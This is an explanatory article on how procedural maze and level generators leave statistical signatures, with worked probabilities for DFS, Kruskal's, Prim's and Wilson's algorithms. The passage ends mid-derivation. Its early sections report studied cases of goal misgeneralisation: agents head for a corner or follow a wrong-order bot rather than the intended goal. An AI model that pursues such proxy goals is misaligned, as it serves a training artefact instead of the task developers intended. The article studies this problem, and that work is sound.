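# Regularities Left by Procedural Data Generators, and How Trained Models Come to Exploit or Pursue Them

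## What is a generator's signature, and when has a policy made it a goal?

Procedural generation means producing content with a program that combines random numbers with fixed rules. Video game developers have long used it to make dungeons and landscapes, and machine-learning developers now use it to make training tasks such as mazes, game levels, logic puzzles and arithmetic problems. The rules keep nearly all instances valid, but they also create patterns that valid instances don't need. For example, one maze program makes few dead ends, and a level program may put the prize in the same place every time. A generator's signature is a statistical regularity of this kind, which its output has but other valid instances of the same task need not have.

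A model trained on a generator's output may rely on the signature instead of learning the task, and an agent may even steer toward it. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2022) trained agents on levels of the platform game CoinRun in which the coin was always at the far right. When the coin was placed elsewhere, the agents still headed for the far right.

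### Seeds, and why developers generate tasks

A generator starts from a seed, a number that fixes all its random choices, so the same seed always gives the same instance. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues generated game levels using seeds drawn from 2^32 possibilities, about 4.3 billion. One of their agents trained on roughly two million different levels, none of which were test levels.

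Variety on that scale guards against memorising. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) trained agents on sixteen generated games, with training sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents trained on few levels did much worse on unseen levels than on familiar ones, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels.

Developers of language models also use generators because checkable problems are scarce. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the model's answer and the result is the reward, so training uses up large numbers of such problems. *REASONING GYM* (2025) supplies more than 100 task generators with adjustable difficulty. *RLVE* (2025) has 400 generated environments, and joint training on all of them raised a small reasoning model's average on six benchmarks by 3.37 percentage points.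 *ReSyn* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) automates the writing of the environments themselves, each with its own instance generator and answer checker. *Reasoning Core* (2026) uses a broad collection of generated tasks for supervised training, where the model learns from given completions instead of rewards. Language models, like game agents, are therefore now trained on whatever regularities the generators leave behind.

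### A maze as a spanning tree

Mazes are a clear example because a valid maze has an exact definition. *How to Generate Perfect Mazes?* (Bellot, Cautrès and colleagues, 2021) defines a perfect maze as one where exactly one path joins any two cells. If the cells are points and the openings between them are links, a perfect maze is a spanning tree of the grid, which is a set of links that connects every cell and contains no loop. Here is one on a four-by-four grid, with start S and goal G.

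```
+---+---+---+---+
| S   o         |
+---+   +---+   +
|     o   o |   |
+   +---+   +---+
|   |     o   o |
+   +   +---+   +
|   |       | G |
+---+---+---+---+
```

The solution path is the route from S through the circles to G. A dead end is a cell with one opening, and this maze has five, counting S and G. A junction is a cell with three or four openings. This maze has three junctions, each with three openings. The other eight cells have two openings each, and a run of these cells is a corridor. For example, the last two cells of the top row form a corridor that leads round to a dead end.

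These counts constrain each other. A spanning tree on $N$ cells has $N-1$ openings (here 15), and every opening belongs to two cells, so the openings per cell add up to $2(N-1)$. Write $D$ for the number of dead ends, $J_3$ for cells with three openings and $J_4$ for cells with four. Then

$$D = 2 + J_3 + 2J_4.$$

A perfect maze can gain a dead end only if the number of junctions changes or the number of openings at them does, which makes it hard to alter one regularity at a time in an experiment.

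A four-by-four grid has 100,352 spanning trees, and each is a valid maze. Maze algorithms differ in how often they produce each tree. *A Configurable Library for Generating and Manipulating Maze Datasets* (Ivanitskiy, Shah and colleagues, 2023) describes software built around this difference. The user sets the algorithm, size and seed, and can change the algorithm to create a controlled shift between training and test data.

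### Two rules, one reward

A developer can use mazes to train a model in two ways. A supervised solver receives a picture of a maze and learns to output a picture of the solution path, with the correct picture as its target. A reinforcement-learning agent moves through the maze step by step. After each move, the environment gives it a number called the reward, which the developer has defined so that the total is higher when the agent does the task well. The agent's policy is its learned rule for choosing actions, and its return is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less.

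Either kind of model can learn a shortcut, a feature that predicts success in training but is not part of the intended task. In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell stars from moons. The stars in the training images were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network learned to use position instead of shape, so it did very well on new images with the same layout but no better than random guessing when position no longer predicted the answer.

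Why didn't training correct this? Take an example from Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*: a mouse searches a maze for cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner. Make it stricter and suppose that the generator *always* puts the cheese there. Let $\Theta$ be the set of mazes that the generator can produce, all of them perfect, and let $V(\pi;\theta)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ in maze $\theta$. Policy $\pi_1$ walks to the cheese by the direct route. Policy $\pi_2$ walks to the corner by the direct route. A perfect maze has only one such route, so both policies make the same move in every state they reach. The same moves from the same start bring the same rewards, and so

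$$V(\pi_1;\theta) = V(\pi_2;\theta) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta.$$

The policies' average rewards over $\Theta$ are then equal under any weighting, whether the weights describe a training set of 200 mazes, one of two billion, or a curriculum that favours hard mazes. Only instances that the generator never makes could distinguish the policies.

The argument does not require agreement on every move. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define a training environment as ambiguous between two objectives if both have the same set of optimal policies on all the training distributions. They prove that, in such an environment, a training method that may output any agent that is optimal in training may output one that pursues the wrong objective elsewhere. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call the general problem underspecification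 in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*.

Real training methods favor some rules over others that are equally good. According to Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, which rule a model learns depends on its inductive biases, meaning the leanings built into it, and on chance, such as its random starting parameters. The stars and moons example illustrates the role of inductive biases. The network that learned positions was fully connected, and Geirhos and colleagues note that the design of a convolutional network would have kept it from that shortcut. So the equality above means that reward won't prevent a model from learning the signature, but it doesn't predict that the model will learn it.

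Generators in practice are often less strict than the one in the example and occasionally put the cheese elsewhere, but rare exceptions do little to distinguish the two policies. If returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and the policies behave differently in a share $\alpha$ of the mazes, their average returns differ by at most $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is one in ten thousand, a test on 1,000 fresh mazes has about a 10% chance of including any that separate them, and one failure in 1,000 is easy to dismiss as noise. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a similar result for training. If the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the shortfall from the optimum that training tolerates, a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere still counts as good enough.

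### What fresh seeds can test

Trained agents are usually tested on held-out seeds, but the same generator turns those seeds into instances from the same $\Theta$, so the equality holds for the test set too. A gap between training and test scores reveals only a policy that works on the levels it has seen and fails on others. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) similarly argues that when an agent trains on all but a few seeds, testing it on the rest checks little beyond whether it has avoided memorising.

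The survey still recommends that protocol as a standard, because researchers used to test agents on their training levels. That seems right, since memorising is a large problem, as the 10,000-level figure shows, and testing on fresh seeds does catch it. The mistake is to treat the same test as evidence of more than the absence of memorising. *REASONING GYM*, for instance, counts it as an advantage that no two generated instances are identical, which removes concerns about memorisation. But the signature remains, because by definition it is present in every instance, however many there are and however different they look.

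A shortcut that works on every instance from a generator does no harm if the model will only ever meet instances from that generator. It becomes a problem when developers want the model to learn the skill rather than just score well on the benchmark, for example when they train on generated puzzles in the hope of improving its general reasoning.

### Detectable, used, pursued

Saying that a model "exploits its generator" can mean three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the next.

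**Detectable** is a claim about data, and no trained model need come into it. Someone picks a statistic, such as the share of dead ends, and shows that its distribution differs between the generator's output and other valid instances. Bellot and colleagues made a comparison of this type when they measured 1,000 mazes from each of thirteen algorithms. A classifier can stand in for the hand-picked statistic. If half the instances come from a distribution $P$ and half from $Q$, the best possible classifier is right with probability

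$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4}\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|,$$

so any reliable accuracy above one half means that a signature exists. The result is always relative to the comparison set. It also leaves open whether the signature is any help in solving the task, and a solver that simply traces the route correctly has no need of it.

Showing that a trained model **used** a regularity requires an intervention. The experimenter changes the regularity, holds everything else fixed, and checks whether performance changes. Geirhos and colleagues repeat an anecdote about rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in wall colour. The rats were smelling the paint, and they lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for smell.

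It is hard to change one property of a maze and hold everything else fixed. By the identity above, a maze with more dead ends must also differ in the number or type of its junctions, and it may have a shorter solution path. A cross-generator test, in which a model trained on one generator's instances is tested on another's, changes many properties at once. A drop in score may mean that the model depends on something about its training distribution, or only that the new mazes are harder. To identify the regularity responsible, the experimenter has to match the two sets of mazes on size, path length and any other property that could plausibly matter.

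Calling a regularity **pursued** is a claim about the agent's goal. To test it, the experimenter separates the reward from the feature that accompanied it in training, for example by moving the cheese out of the corner. The claim holds if the agent stays competent but still heads for the corner. This is called goal misgeneralisation. Shah and colleagues show how it differs from a loss of ability, using an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. The agent got stuck when they flipped its view upside down. When they instead replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it, still steering well around obstacles, and repeatedly incurred penalties. For a failure to count as goal misgeneralisation, they also require that the agent could still do the intended task in the new setting, or could do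 it after a little tuning; otherwise they treat it as a failure of ability.

Langosco and colleagues turn "heads for" into a calculation. Take a trajectory $\tau$, the record of what the agent did, and compare two explanations of it. One treats the agent as optimising some reward function $R$, and the other treats it as a device $d$, a fixed rule with no objective:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

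Here $\eta$ is the prior weight on each candidate. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the true reward is low in the new environment and $p_{\text{agt}}$ exceeds $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average. Whether a case meets this definition depends on the priors, and one natural choice for $p(\tau\mid R)$ is intractable, so most experiments use simpler behavioural evidence.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents in generated eight-by-eight mazes to reach an object of a given shape and colour. They then put two objects in new mazes and recorded which one the agent reached first, over 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs. They fitted one score per object to part of the data, and the scores predicted the more frequent choice in the remaining pairs 89.73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Nothing in training had required such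 consistency. The preferences concerned shapes and colours, not any trace of the maze algorithm, but the method would also work for such traces.

Shah and colleagues say that their definition of a goal requires only behaviour that fits one, not an internal representation. They also apply it beyond reinforcement learning, to any learning system, and on that broad reading almost any consistent error could count as a goal. A narrower reading is more useful for mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues distinguish shortcut policies from shortcut reward functions, and only the latter concern what an agent is trying to reach. A supervised maze solver can use a signature, in which case its drawn paths get worse when the regularity changes. But the solver does not move through the maze, so it cannot head toward a correlate, and its failure on a cross-generator test is not evidence of a misplaced goal.

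## How do DFS, Kruskal's, Prim's and Wilson's algorithms each build a maze?

The regularities in a generator's mazes come from its rule for choosing which wall to remove next. All four algorithms start from a grid with every wall standing and remove walls until the maze is perfect, but they differ in which perfect mazes they can produce and how often they produce each.

A grid of ordinary size has too many spanning trees for anyone to list these probabilities. A 10-by-10 grid has about 5.69 × 10^42, according to *Searching the Nodes of a Graph* (2009). A grid of two rows and three columns has only 15, few enough to work out every probability by hand.

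```
A --- B --- C
|     |     |
D --- E --- F
```

The lines mark the seven possible passages. A perfect maze on six cells opens five of them and leaves two walls standing. The middle passage, BE, splits the grid into two square loops. If BE is open, each square needs one wall among its other three passages, which gives 3 × 3 = 9 mazes. If BE is closed, the other six passages form one large loop, and the second wall can go in any of six places. That makes 15. As a check, Klenke (2017), in *The Random Spanning Tree on Ladder-like Graphs*, gives the number of spanning trees for two rows and $n$ columns as

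$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{3}}\left((2+\sqrt{3})^n-(2-\sqrt{3})^n\right),$$

which is 15 at $n=3$.

A two-by-two grid is too small to distinguish DFS from a random start, Kruskal's and Wilson's. It has one loop and four mazes, and all three algorithms produce each maze with probability 1/4.

### Depth-first search

A DFS program picks a start cell, moves to a random unvisited neighbour and removes the wall between the two. It repeats this until the current cell has no unvisited neighbours. Then it backs up along its route to the most recent cell that still has one, and carves a new branch from there. It stops when it has backed up to the start. As *Generalized Graph Search Trees* (2026) notes, every cell in the finished maze except the start was reached from whichever of its neighbours the search had visited last before it.

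This procedure cannot produce some mazes. Call one cell an ancestor of another if the route from the search's start to the second cell passes through the first. In a DFS maze, every remaining wall between two cells separates a cell from one of its ancestors. Suppose a wall separates neighbouring cells $u$ and $v$, and the search reached $u$ first. The search can't backtrack from $u$ to an earlier cell until it has visited $v$, so the route to $v$ must pass through $u$, which makes $u$ an ancestor of $v$.

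Conversely, if a perfect maze has this property for some start cell, a depth-first search from that cell can produce the maze by following its branches in any order. *A Parameterized Complexity Analysis of Bounded Height Depth-first Search Trees* (2025) uses this property to define a DFS tree as a spanning tree with no "cross-edges", which are unused connections between two separate branches.

Two regularities follow that anyone can check by eye:

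- The start cell is always a dead end (on any grid with at least two rows and two columns). After the first move, the search can reach every other cell without going through the start again, so it visits them all before it returns.
- Two dead ends are never neighbours unless one of them is the start cell. A dead end other than the start has no descendants, so it can't be the ancestor of the cell next door.

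The four-by-four maze drawn in the previous section breaks the rule. The goal cell G and the cell to its left are both dead ends, so a search would have to start at one of them. But from either start, some other wall separates two branches, so DFS can never produce this maze, even though it is valid. A program can run this check on mazes of any size, and *Recognizing Graph Search Trees* (Beisegel, Denkert and colleagues, 2018) credits Korach and Ostfeld with showing in 1989 that an efficient algorithm exists.

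On the small grid, DFS can produce 14 of the 15 mazes. The missing one has the shape of an H on its side:

```
+---+---+---+
|           |
+---+   +---+
|           |
+---+---+---+
```

All four corners are dead ends here, and they form two pairs of neighbours, A with D and C with F. The start cell can account for only one of these pairs.

The probabilities for the other 14 come from following every route the search can take. By symmetry, one corner start and one middle start cover every case.

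| Start | Route | Probability | BE | Dead ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A, D, E, B, C, F | 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 | open | 2 |
| A | A, D, E, F, C, B | 1/4 | closed | 2 |
| A | A, B, C, F, E, D | 1/4 | closed | 2 |
| A | A, B, E, then D and F–C in either order | 1/4 | open | 3 |
| B | B, A, D, E, F, C | 1/3 | closed | 2 |
| B | B, C, F, E, D, A | 1/3 | closed | 2 |
| B | B, E, then D–A and F–C in either order | 1/3 | open | 3 |

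A random start is a corner with probability 4/6 and a middle cell with probability 2/6. DFS therefore leaves BE closed with probability

$$\tfrac{4}{6}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{2}{6}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3}=\tfrac{5}{9}.$$

The mean number of dead ends is 9/4 from a corner and 7/3 from a middle cell, so overall it is

$$\tfrac{4}{6}\cdot\tfrac{9}{4}+\tfrac{2}{6}\cdot\tfrac{7}{3}=\tfrac{41}{18}\approx 2.28.$$

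The table also shows how much the choice of starting cell can matter. A DFS program that always starts in the top-left corner can produce only four of the 15 mazes, each a quarter of the time. Two implementations of DFS may therefore have different signatures.

### Kruskal's algorithm

Kruskal's algorithm shuffles the list of possible passages and goes through it in order, rather than moving through the grid. It opens a passage if the cells on either side are not yet connected, and leaves the wall standing if they are, since opening it would create a loop.

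Shuffling the passages is equivalent to giving each one an independent random weight and taking the lightest first. The result is the minimal spanning tree, the tree whose passages have the smallest total weight. Only the order of the weights matters, as *Observables of random spanning trees in random environment* (2025) points out, so any continuous distribution of weights gives the same mazes. If the order from lightest to heaviest is DE, CF, AB, EF, AD, BC, BE, Kruskal's opens the first five and skips BC and BE because each would close a loop.

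This process can produce any spanning tree, because the shuffle might put that tree's passages first, but the trees are not equally likely. The probabilities are easiest to find by running the process backwards, starting with every passage open and repeatedly closing the heaviest passage that still lies on a loop. *Models of random spanning trees* (Babson, Duchin and colleagues, 2024) explains that Kruskal proved this gives the same tree. At each step, all the passages that lie on loops are equally likely to close next.

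In the 2-by-3 grid, all seven passages lie on loops at first. Consider a maze with BE open and walls at AB and CF. The process might close AB first, with probability 1/7. Only the right-hand square is then still a loop, with four passages, and CF is the next to close with probability 1/4. Closing CF first and AB second is just as likely. The maze has probability

$$\tfrac{1}{7}\cdot\tfrac{1}{4}+\tfrac{1}{7}\cdot\tfrac{1}{4}=\tfrac{1}{14},$$

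and the same sum applies to all nine mazes with BE open.

Now take a maze with walls at BE and AB. If BE closes first, the remaining loop has six passages, and AB follows with probability 1/6. If AB closes first, the remaining loop has four, and BE follows with probability 1/4. So

$$\tfrac{1}{7}\cdot\tfrac{1}{6}+\tfrac{1}{7}\cdot\tfrac{1}{4}=\tfrac{5}{84}.$$

This holds for all six mazes with BE closed. The total is 9/14 + 30/84 = 1, as it should be.

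The same reasoning works on any grid. If a tree $T$ leaves $k$ walls standing, then

$$P(T)=\sum_{\alpha}\prod_{i=1}^{k}\frac{1}{c_i(\alpha)},$$

where $\alpha$ runs over all orders in which those $k$ walls could close and $c_i(\alpha)$ is the number of passages that lie on a loop just before the $i$-th closes. Babson and colleagues prove this formula alongside an older one, due to Lyons and Peres, that runs over the tree's open passages instead. Both have too many terms for large grids.

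But the formula suggests which mazes Kruskal's is more likely to build. A tree is more likely when few passages remain on loops as its walls close, which tends to happen when each wall blocks only a short loop. Tapp (2024), in *On the Minimum Spanning Tree Distribution in Grids*, relates this to a tree's average stretch, the mean distance through the maze between cells that are neighbours in the grid. He estimated the probabilities of 200 random trees and two special ones on an eight-by-eight grid, and the trees with lower stretch tended to be more probable. He knows of no rigorous bound that connects stretch to probability. The small grid fits the pattern, with an average stretch of 11/7 when BE is open and 13/7 when it is closed.

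Tapp also proves bounds on how uneven the distribution can be. On a large $n$-by-$n$ grid, every tree's probability under Kruskal's lies roughly between $(1/4)^{n^2}$ and $(1/2)^{n^2}$. If all trees were equally likely, each would have probability about $(1/3.21)^{n^2}$. These bounds allow one maze to be enormously more likely than another, though every maze has a nonzero probability.

A small change in the weights can remove the bias, at least in simple cases. Babson and colleagues consider a square with one diagonal, which has eight spanning trees. Four of them use the diagonal, and under Kruskal's these four have a combined probability of 8/15 instead of 1/2. If the diagonal draws its weight from a range about 0.03 higher than the other edges do, all eight trees become equally likely. A suitable upward shift for BE would do the same on the 2-by-3 grid, because the nine mazes with BE open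 would remain equally likely among themselves, and so would the other six. But Babson and colleagues also prove that shifts can't make the trees equally likely when four or more points are all connected to each other.

### Prim's algorithm, and other programs called Prim's

Prim's algorithm also gives every possible passage a random weight, but it grows the maze outward from a single cell. At each step it opens the lightest passage that leads from the carved region to a cell outside it. Starting from B with the example weights above, it opens AB, AD, DE, EF and CF, the same five passages as Kruskal's but in a different order.

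Kruskal's and Prim's algorithms always agree because both produce the minimal spanning tree. A passage is missing from this tree exactly when it is the heaviest on some loop, a fact that Tang and Zhang (2026) use to introduce Prim's algorithm in *From second moments to pairwise negative correlation*. Kruskal's leaves a passage closed only when opening it would complete a loop of lighter passages, so that passage is the heaviest on the loop. Prim's never opens a passage that is the heaviest on a loop. Any loop through a passage it opens must cross the boundary of the carved region a second time, and the second crossing must be heavier, or Prim's would have chosen it instead.

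So the start cell has no effect on a maze made by Prim's, and the finished maze shows no sign that it grew outward. For the same reason, a cross-generator test between Kruskal's and true Prim's only tests fresh seeds.

However, much of the maze code called Prim's doesn't use weights. One common version, often called "simplified" Prim's, chooses at random at each step from all the passages that lead out of the carved region. A "modified" version picks a random cell bordering the carved region and joins it to a random carved neighbour. The "Prim" that Bellot and colleagues describe also picks an outside cell at random, so their measurements for it are not measurements of minimal spanning trees. They add that another algorithm, Growing Tree, behaves like Prim's if it extends a random carved cell, though this rule differs from the others.

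Fresh draws are not equivalent to fixed random weights. Suppose the maze is only the left-hand square (A, B, D and E), the start is A, and AB opens first. The next passage is either AD or BE. In true Prim's, AB opened first because it was lighter than AD. That leaves three equally likely orders of AB, AD and BE, and AD is lighter than BE in only one of them, so AD opens next with probability 1/3. The simplified version draws afresh between AD and BE, so it opens AD with probability 1/2.

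True Prim's leaves each of the square's four walls standing with probability 1/4. The simplified and modified versions leave AB and AD standing with probability 1/8 each, and BE and DE with probability 3/8 each. The start cell is therefore a dead end a quarter of the time in those two versions, compared with half the time under true Prim's and always under DFS.

On the 2-by-3 grid, true Prim's opens BE with probability 9/14 (64%) from any starting cell. The simplified version opens it with probability 16/27 (59%) from a corner and 65/81 (80%) from a middle cell. With a random starting cell, the simplified version makes 2597/972 dead ends on average and the modified version makes 5185/1944, both about 2.67. True Prim's and Kruskal's both average 18/7, or about 2.57. A dataset's documentation should therefore specify which version of Prim's was used, and a researcher who finds only the name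 should read the code.

### Wilson's algorithm

Wilson's algorithm is the only one of the four that gives every perfect maze the same probability. Wilson (1996), in *Generating Random Spanning Trees More Quickly than the Cover Time*, builds the tree from random walks with their loops removed. The program marks one cell as the beginning of the maze. It then picks any unmarked cell and walks at random from there, choosing each neighbour with equal probability, until it reaches the maze. Whenever the walk returns to a cell on its current route, the program erases the loop it has just made. The remaining route becomes part of the maze, and the program starts another walk from a cell still outside it.

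For example, suppose A is the first marked cell and a walk from F visits F, E, D, E, B, A. When the walk returns to E, the program erases the detour through D, so the route F, E, B, A joins the maze. If the next walks go from D straight to A and from C straight to F, the maze is complete, with walls at DE and BC.

Wilson's proof that this gives equal probabilities replaces the walks with stacks of cards. The first marked cell is the root, and every other cell has an endless stack, with each card naming one of the cell's neighbours at random. Each top card is an arrow from its cell to the neighbour it names. If the arrows form a loop, the top card of every cell on it is discarded, which exposes new arrows. This repeats until no loops remain. The arrows then lead from every cell to the root, so they form a spanning tree.

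Several loops may be present at once, so Wilson has to show that the order of removal doesn't matter. Suppose two loops are on top of the stacks. If they shared a cell, they would be the same loop, because each cell's top card points to only one next cell and both loops would follow the same cards from there. Two different loops therefore have no cell in common, and removing one leaves the other in place. Wilson extends this to whole sequences of removals and shows that the stacks alone determine which loops come off and which tree is left. The random walk with loop erasure is one convenient order for removing them.

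The probabilities then follow from the independence of the cards. The chance of discarding a particular collection of loops $C$ and ending with a particular tree $T$ is the chance of the cards in $C$ multiplied by the chance of the cards in $T$. Any tree can lie beneath any such collection. And every tree uses exactly one card from each cell other than the root, so its chance is

$$\prod_{u\neq \text{root}}\frac{1}{\text{number of neighbours of }u},$$

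which doesn't depend on the tree. With A as the root of the 2-by-3 grid, cells C, D and F have two neighbours each and B and E have three, so the product is (1/2)³ × (1/3)² = 1/72 for every tree. Whatever loops came off first, the 15 trees are equally likely, and each has probability 1/15.

BE is therefore open with probability 9/15. A result about electrical circuits, which Kirchhoff proved in the nineteenth century and Klenke restates, gives an independent check. If every possible passage is a one-ohm resistor, the probability that a uniform spanning tree contains a given passage equals the effective resistance between that passage's ends. Between B and E, the direct resistor is in parallel with two routes of three ohms each, so the resistance is 1/(1 + 1/3 + 1/3) = 3/5 = 9/15.

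Before Wilson, Aldous and Broder had independently found a uniform method that uses a single random walk. The walk continues until it has visited every cell, and the program opens the passage through which it first enters each one. Wilson showed that his method takes at most twice as long as theirs and is usually much faster. It is still slow for a maze generator, because the early walks can take a long time to reach the small part of the maze already built. In benchmarks of the maze library by Ivanitskiy and colleagues, generating a maze took an average of 768 milliseconds with Wilson's and 31 with DFS. A developer who needs millions of training mazes thus has a practical reason to choose DFS, even though it is the only one of the four algorithms that can't produce every maze.

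### What "uniform" means

The table compares the complete distributions. Each probability is for one maze in its row, and the DFS probabilities assume a random start cell.

| Walls left standing | Mazes | Dead ends | DFS | Wilson's | Kruskal's and true Prim's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BE and one of AB, BC, DE, EF | 4 | 2 | 7/72 | 1/15 | 5/84 |
| BE and one of AD, CF | 2 | 2 | 1/12 | 1/15 | 5/84 |
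| AB and EF, or BC and DE | 2 | 2 | 1/12 | 1/15 | 1/14 |
| AB and BC, or DE and EF | 2 | 3 | 1/18 | 1/15 | 1/14 |
| AD or CF, and a horizontal passage in the other square | 4 | 3 | 1/24 | 1/15 | 1/14 |
| AD and CF (the H shape) | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1/15 | 1/14 |
| **Mean dead ends** | | | 41/18 ≈ 2.28 | 38/15 ≈ 2.53 | 18/7 ≈ 2.57 |

Eight of the 15 mazes have two dead ends, six have three and one has four, so Wilson's algorithm averages (16 + 18 + 4)/15 = 38/15 dead ends. Kruskal's makes two dead ends with probability 1/2, three with probability 3/7 and four with probability 1/14, which averages to 18/7. DFS makes three with probability 5/18 and otherwise two, which averages to 41/18.

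DFS differs most from the others, consistently favouring mazes that are one long corridor. Wilson's and Kruskal's differ much less from each other. *Spanning Trees and Redistricting* (2022) describes uniform trees as more "path-like" and minimal spanning trees as relatively "bushier". That is a fair rule of thumb, but it does not hold for every maze in the table. Kruskal's gives the H, the bushiest maze available, exactly the same probability as the two mazes in the third row, which have no junctions. All three have BE open, so their walls block only short loops.

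Even a gap this small can affect programs that use the trees. Some programs that draw random electoral districts merge two districts and split them again along a random spanning tree. Tapp notes that programs using minimal spanning trees produce more compact districts than those using uniform ones, an effect researchers have measured but not fully explained.

Wilson's algorithm makes every tree equally likely, but some features of the maze are still more common than others, so it has a signature too. On the small grid, a uniform maze has BE open 9 times in 15 and each of the other passages open 11 times in 15. It has two dead ends 8 times in 15, three dead ends 6 times and four only once, in the H. A generator could instead pick the number of dead ends with equal chances, and then a maze with that number. That rule would also be even-handed, but it would produce the H a third of the time,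 and its mazes would look quite different.

Uniform sampling therefore has a typical texture, which becomes more predictable on large grids because the share of dead ends is an average over many cells. Wilson's can produce a maze that is a single corridor through all 100 cells of a 10-by-10 grid, but such mazes are so small a fraction of the 5.69 × 10^42 possible 10-by-10 mazes that no training set generated with Wilson's will contain one. A model trained on that data will have no examples of them, just as if the algorithm could not produce them.

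## How much do the finished mazes differ?

DFS mazes have about a third as many dead ends as mazes from the other algorithms, and their solution paths are more than four times as long. Wilson's and Kruskal's mazes are too alike to tell apart by looking at one of each. The table gives typical figures for mazes of 100 by 100 cells with the start and goal in opposite corners.

| Algorithm | Dead ends (% of cells) | Solution path (% of cells) | Solution path (cells) |
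|---|---|---|---|
| DFS | 10 | 19.0 | 1,900 |
| Wilson's | 29 | 4.5 | 450 |
| Kruskal's and true Prim's | 30 | 4.1 | 410 |
| Simplified Prim's | 32 | 2.3 | 230 |
| Modified Prim's | 36 | 2.3 | 230 |

A path between opposite corners of this grid needs at least 199 cells, so the solutions in the last two rows are nearly direct. Both of those programs spread evenly outward from a starting cell, and most routes lead away from it fairly directly. True Prim's goes around passages with heavy weights and returns to them later, so its routes wind more.

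### Counts that move together

Dead ends and junctions look like separate clues to a maze's origin, but the identity from the first section, $D = 2 + J_3 + 2J_4$, ties them together. In a large maze the 2 hardly matters. The share of dead ends then equals the share of three-way junctions plus twice the share of four-way ones. All the shares add up to 1, so the share of corridor cells is

$$c = 1 - 2d + j_4,$$

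where $d$ and $j_4$ are the shares of dead ends and four-way junctions. A DFS maze with 10% dead ends must therefore consist of at least 80% corridor cells. Once someone has measured $d$ and $j_4$, the other two shares contain no new information.

*Mazes for Programmers* (Buck, 2015) charts three-way and four-way junctions for eleven maze algorithms. DFS and a close relative, Hunt-and-Kill, have far fewer of both than most of the others, which by the identity is equivalent to their shortage of dead ends. The result for Binary Tree is more informative, because its mazes have no four-way junctions. In one version of that algorithm, each cell opens a passage either up or left. A cell can gain further openings only from its right-hand and lower neighbours, so it never has more than three. Away from the edges, each of those neighbours opens toward the cell with probability 1/2, so the cell has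 a probability of 1/4 of being a dead end. That is not far from the 29% of cells that are dead ends in Wilson's mazes, but a single four-way junction rules out Binary Tree.

Bellot and colleagues used two less obvious measures on their 40-by-40 mazes. The first is the number of "non-significant" walls. To find them, a program starts at the loose end of each wall and deletes segments until it reaches a point where at least three walls met in the original maze. A person solving the maze can ignore the deleted segments, so a maze with many of them is quicker to scan. The second measure, difficulty, is the logarithm of a product with one factor for each branch of the maze. A branch's factor grows with its length and with how close together its turns are.

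| Algorithm | Non-significant walls | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| DFS | 635.3 | 31.74 |
| Binary Tree | 817.4 | 25.57 |
| Wilson's | 822.2 | 35.18 |
| Aldous–Broder | 823.5 | 34.88 |
| Kruskal's | 844.5 | 33.87 |
| "Prim" (picks an outside cell at random) | 868.6 | 25.13 |

Every perfect maze of this size has exactly 1,521 inner walls, because 1,599 of the grid's 3,120 possible passages are open. Non-significant walls make up 42% of the total for DFS and 54% for Wilson's.

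Aldous–Broder and Wilson's both give every maze the same probability, so any difference between their averages must be due to chance. Their averages differ by 1.3 walls and 0.30 points of difficulty. The differences between Wilson's and Kruskal's are much larger, at 22.3 walls and 1.31 points, so they are probably real, though small.

Two generators can be similar on one measure and very different on another. DFS scores only about two points below Kruskal's on difficulty, despite having a third as many dead ends. Binary Tree is within five walls of Wilson's, but it can't produce a four-way junction.

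### Exact shares for uniform mazes

For Wilson's algorithm, the share of dead ends on a large grid has an exact value,

$$\frac{8}{\pi^2}\left(1-\frac{2}{\pi}\right) \approx 29.45\%.$$

Burton and Pemantle, in *Local Characteristics, Entropy and Limit Theorems for Spanning Trees and Domino Tilings*, obtain it with a theorem that turns questions about random trees into questions about electric currents. Put a one-ohm resistor at every possible passage. For passages $e$ and $f$, let $M(e,f)$ be the current through $f$ when one ampere enters the network at one end of $e$ and leaves at the other. If $T$ is a uniform spanning tree, then

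$$P(e_1,\dots,e_k \in T) = \det \big[M(e_i,e_j)\big].$$

For one passage, this is the resistance rule that served as a check on Wilson's algorithm in the previous section. For two passages, the determinant is $M(e,e)M(f,f) - M(e,f)M(f,e)$. A two-by-two grid is small enough to verify it. One ampere sent across a passage splits into 3/4 through that passage and 1/4 the long way round, through the other three. The theorem gives

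$$\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^2 - \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

as the probability that two particular passages are both open. That is correct, because the grid has four mazes, each with one wall, and the wall is at neither passage in two of them.

Now take a cell far from the edges of a large grid, and send one ampere from it to its right-hand neighbour. Half the current takes the direct passage. A share of $1/2 - 1/\pi$, about 18.2%, leaves the cell upward, the same share leaves downward, and the remaining $2/\pi - 1/2$, about 13.7%, goes left. With the passages in the order right, up, left, down, the matrix is

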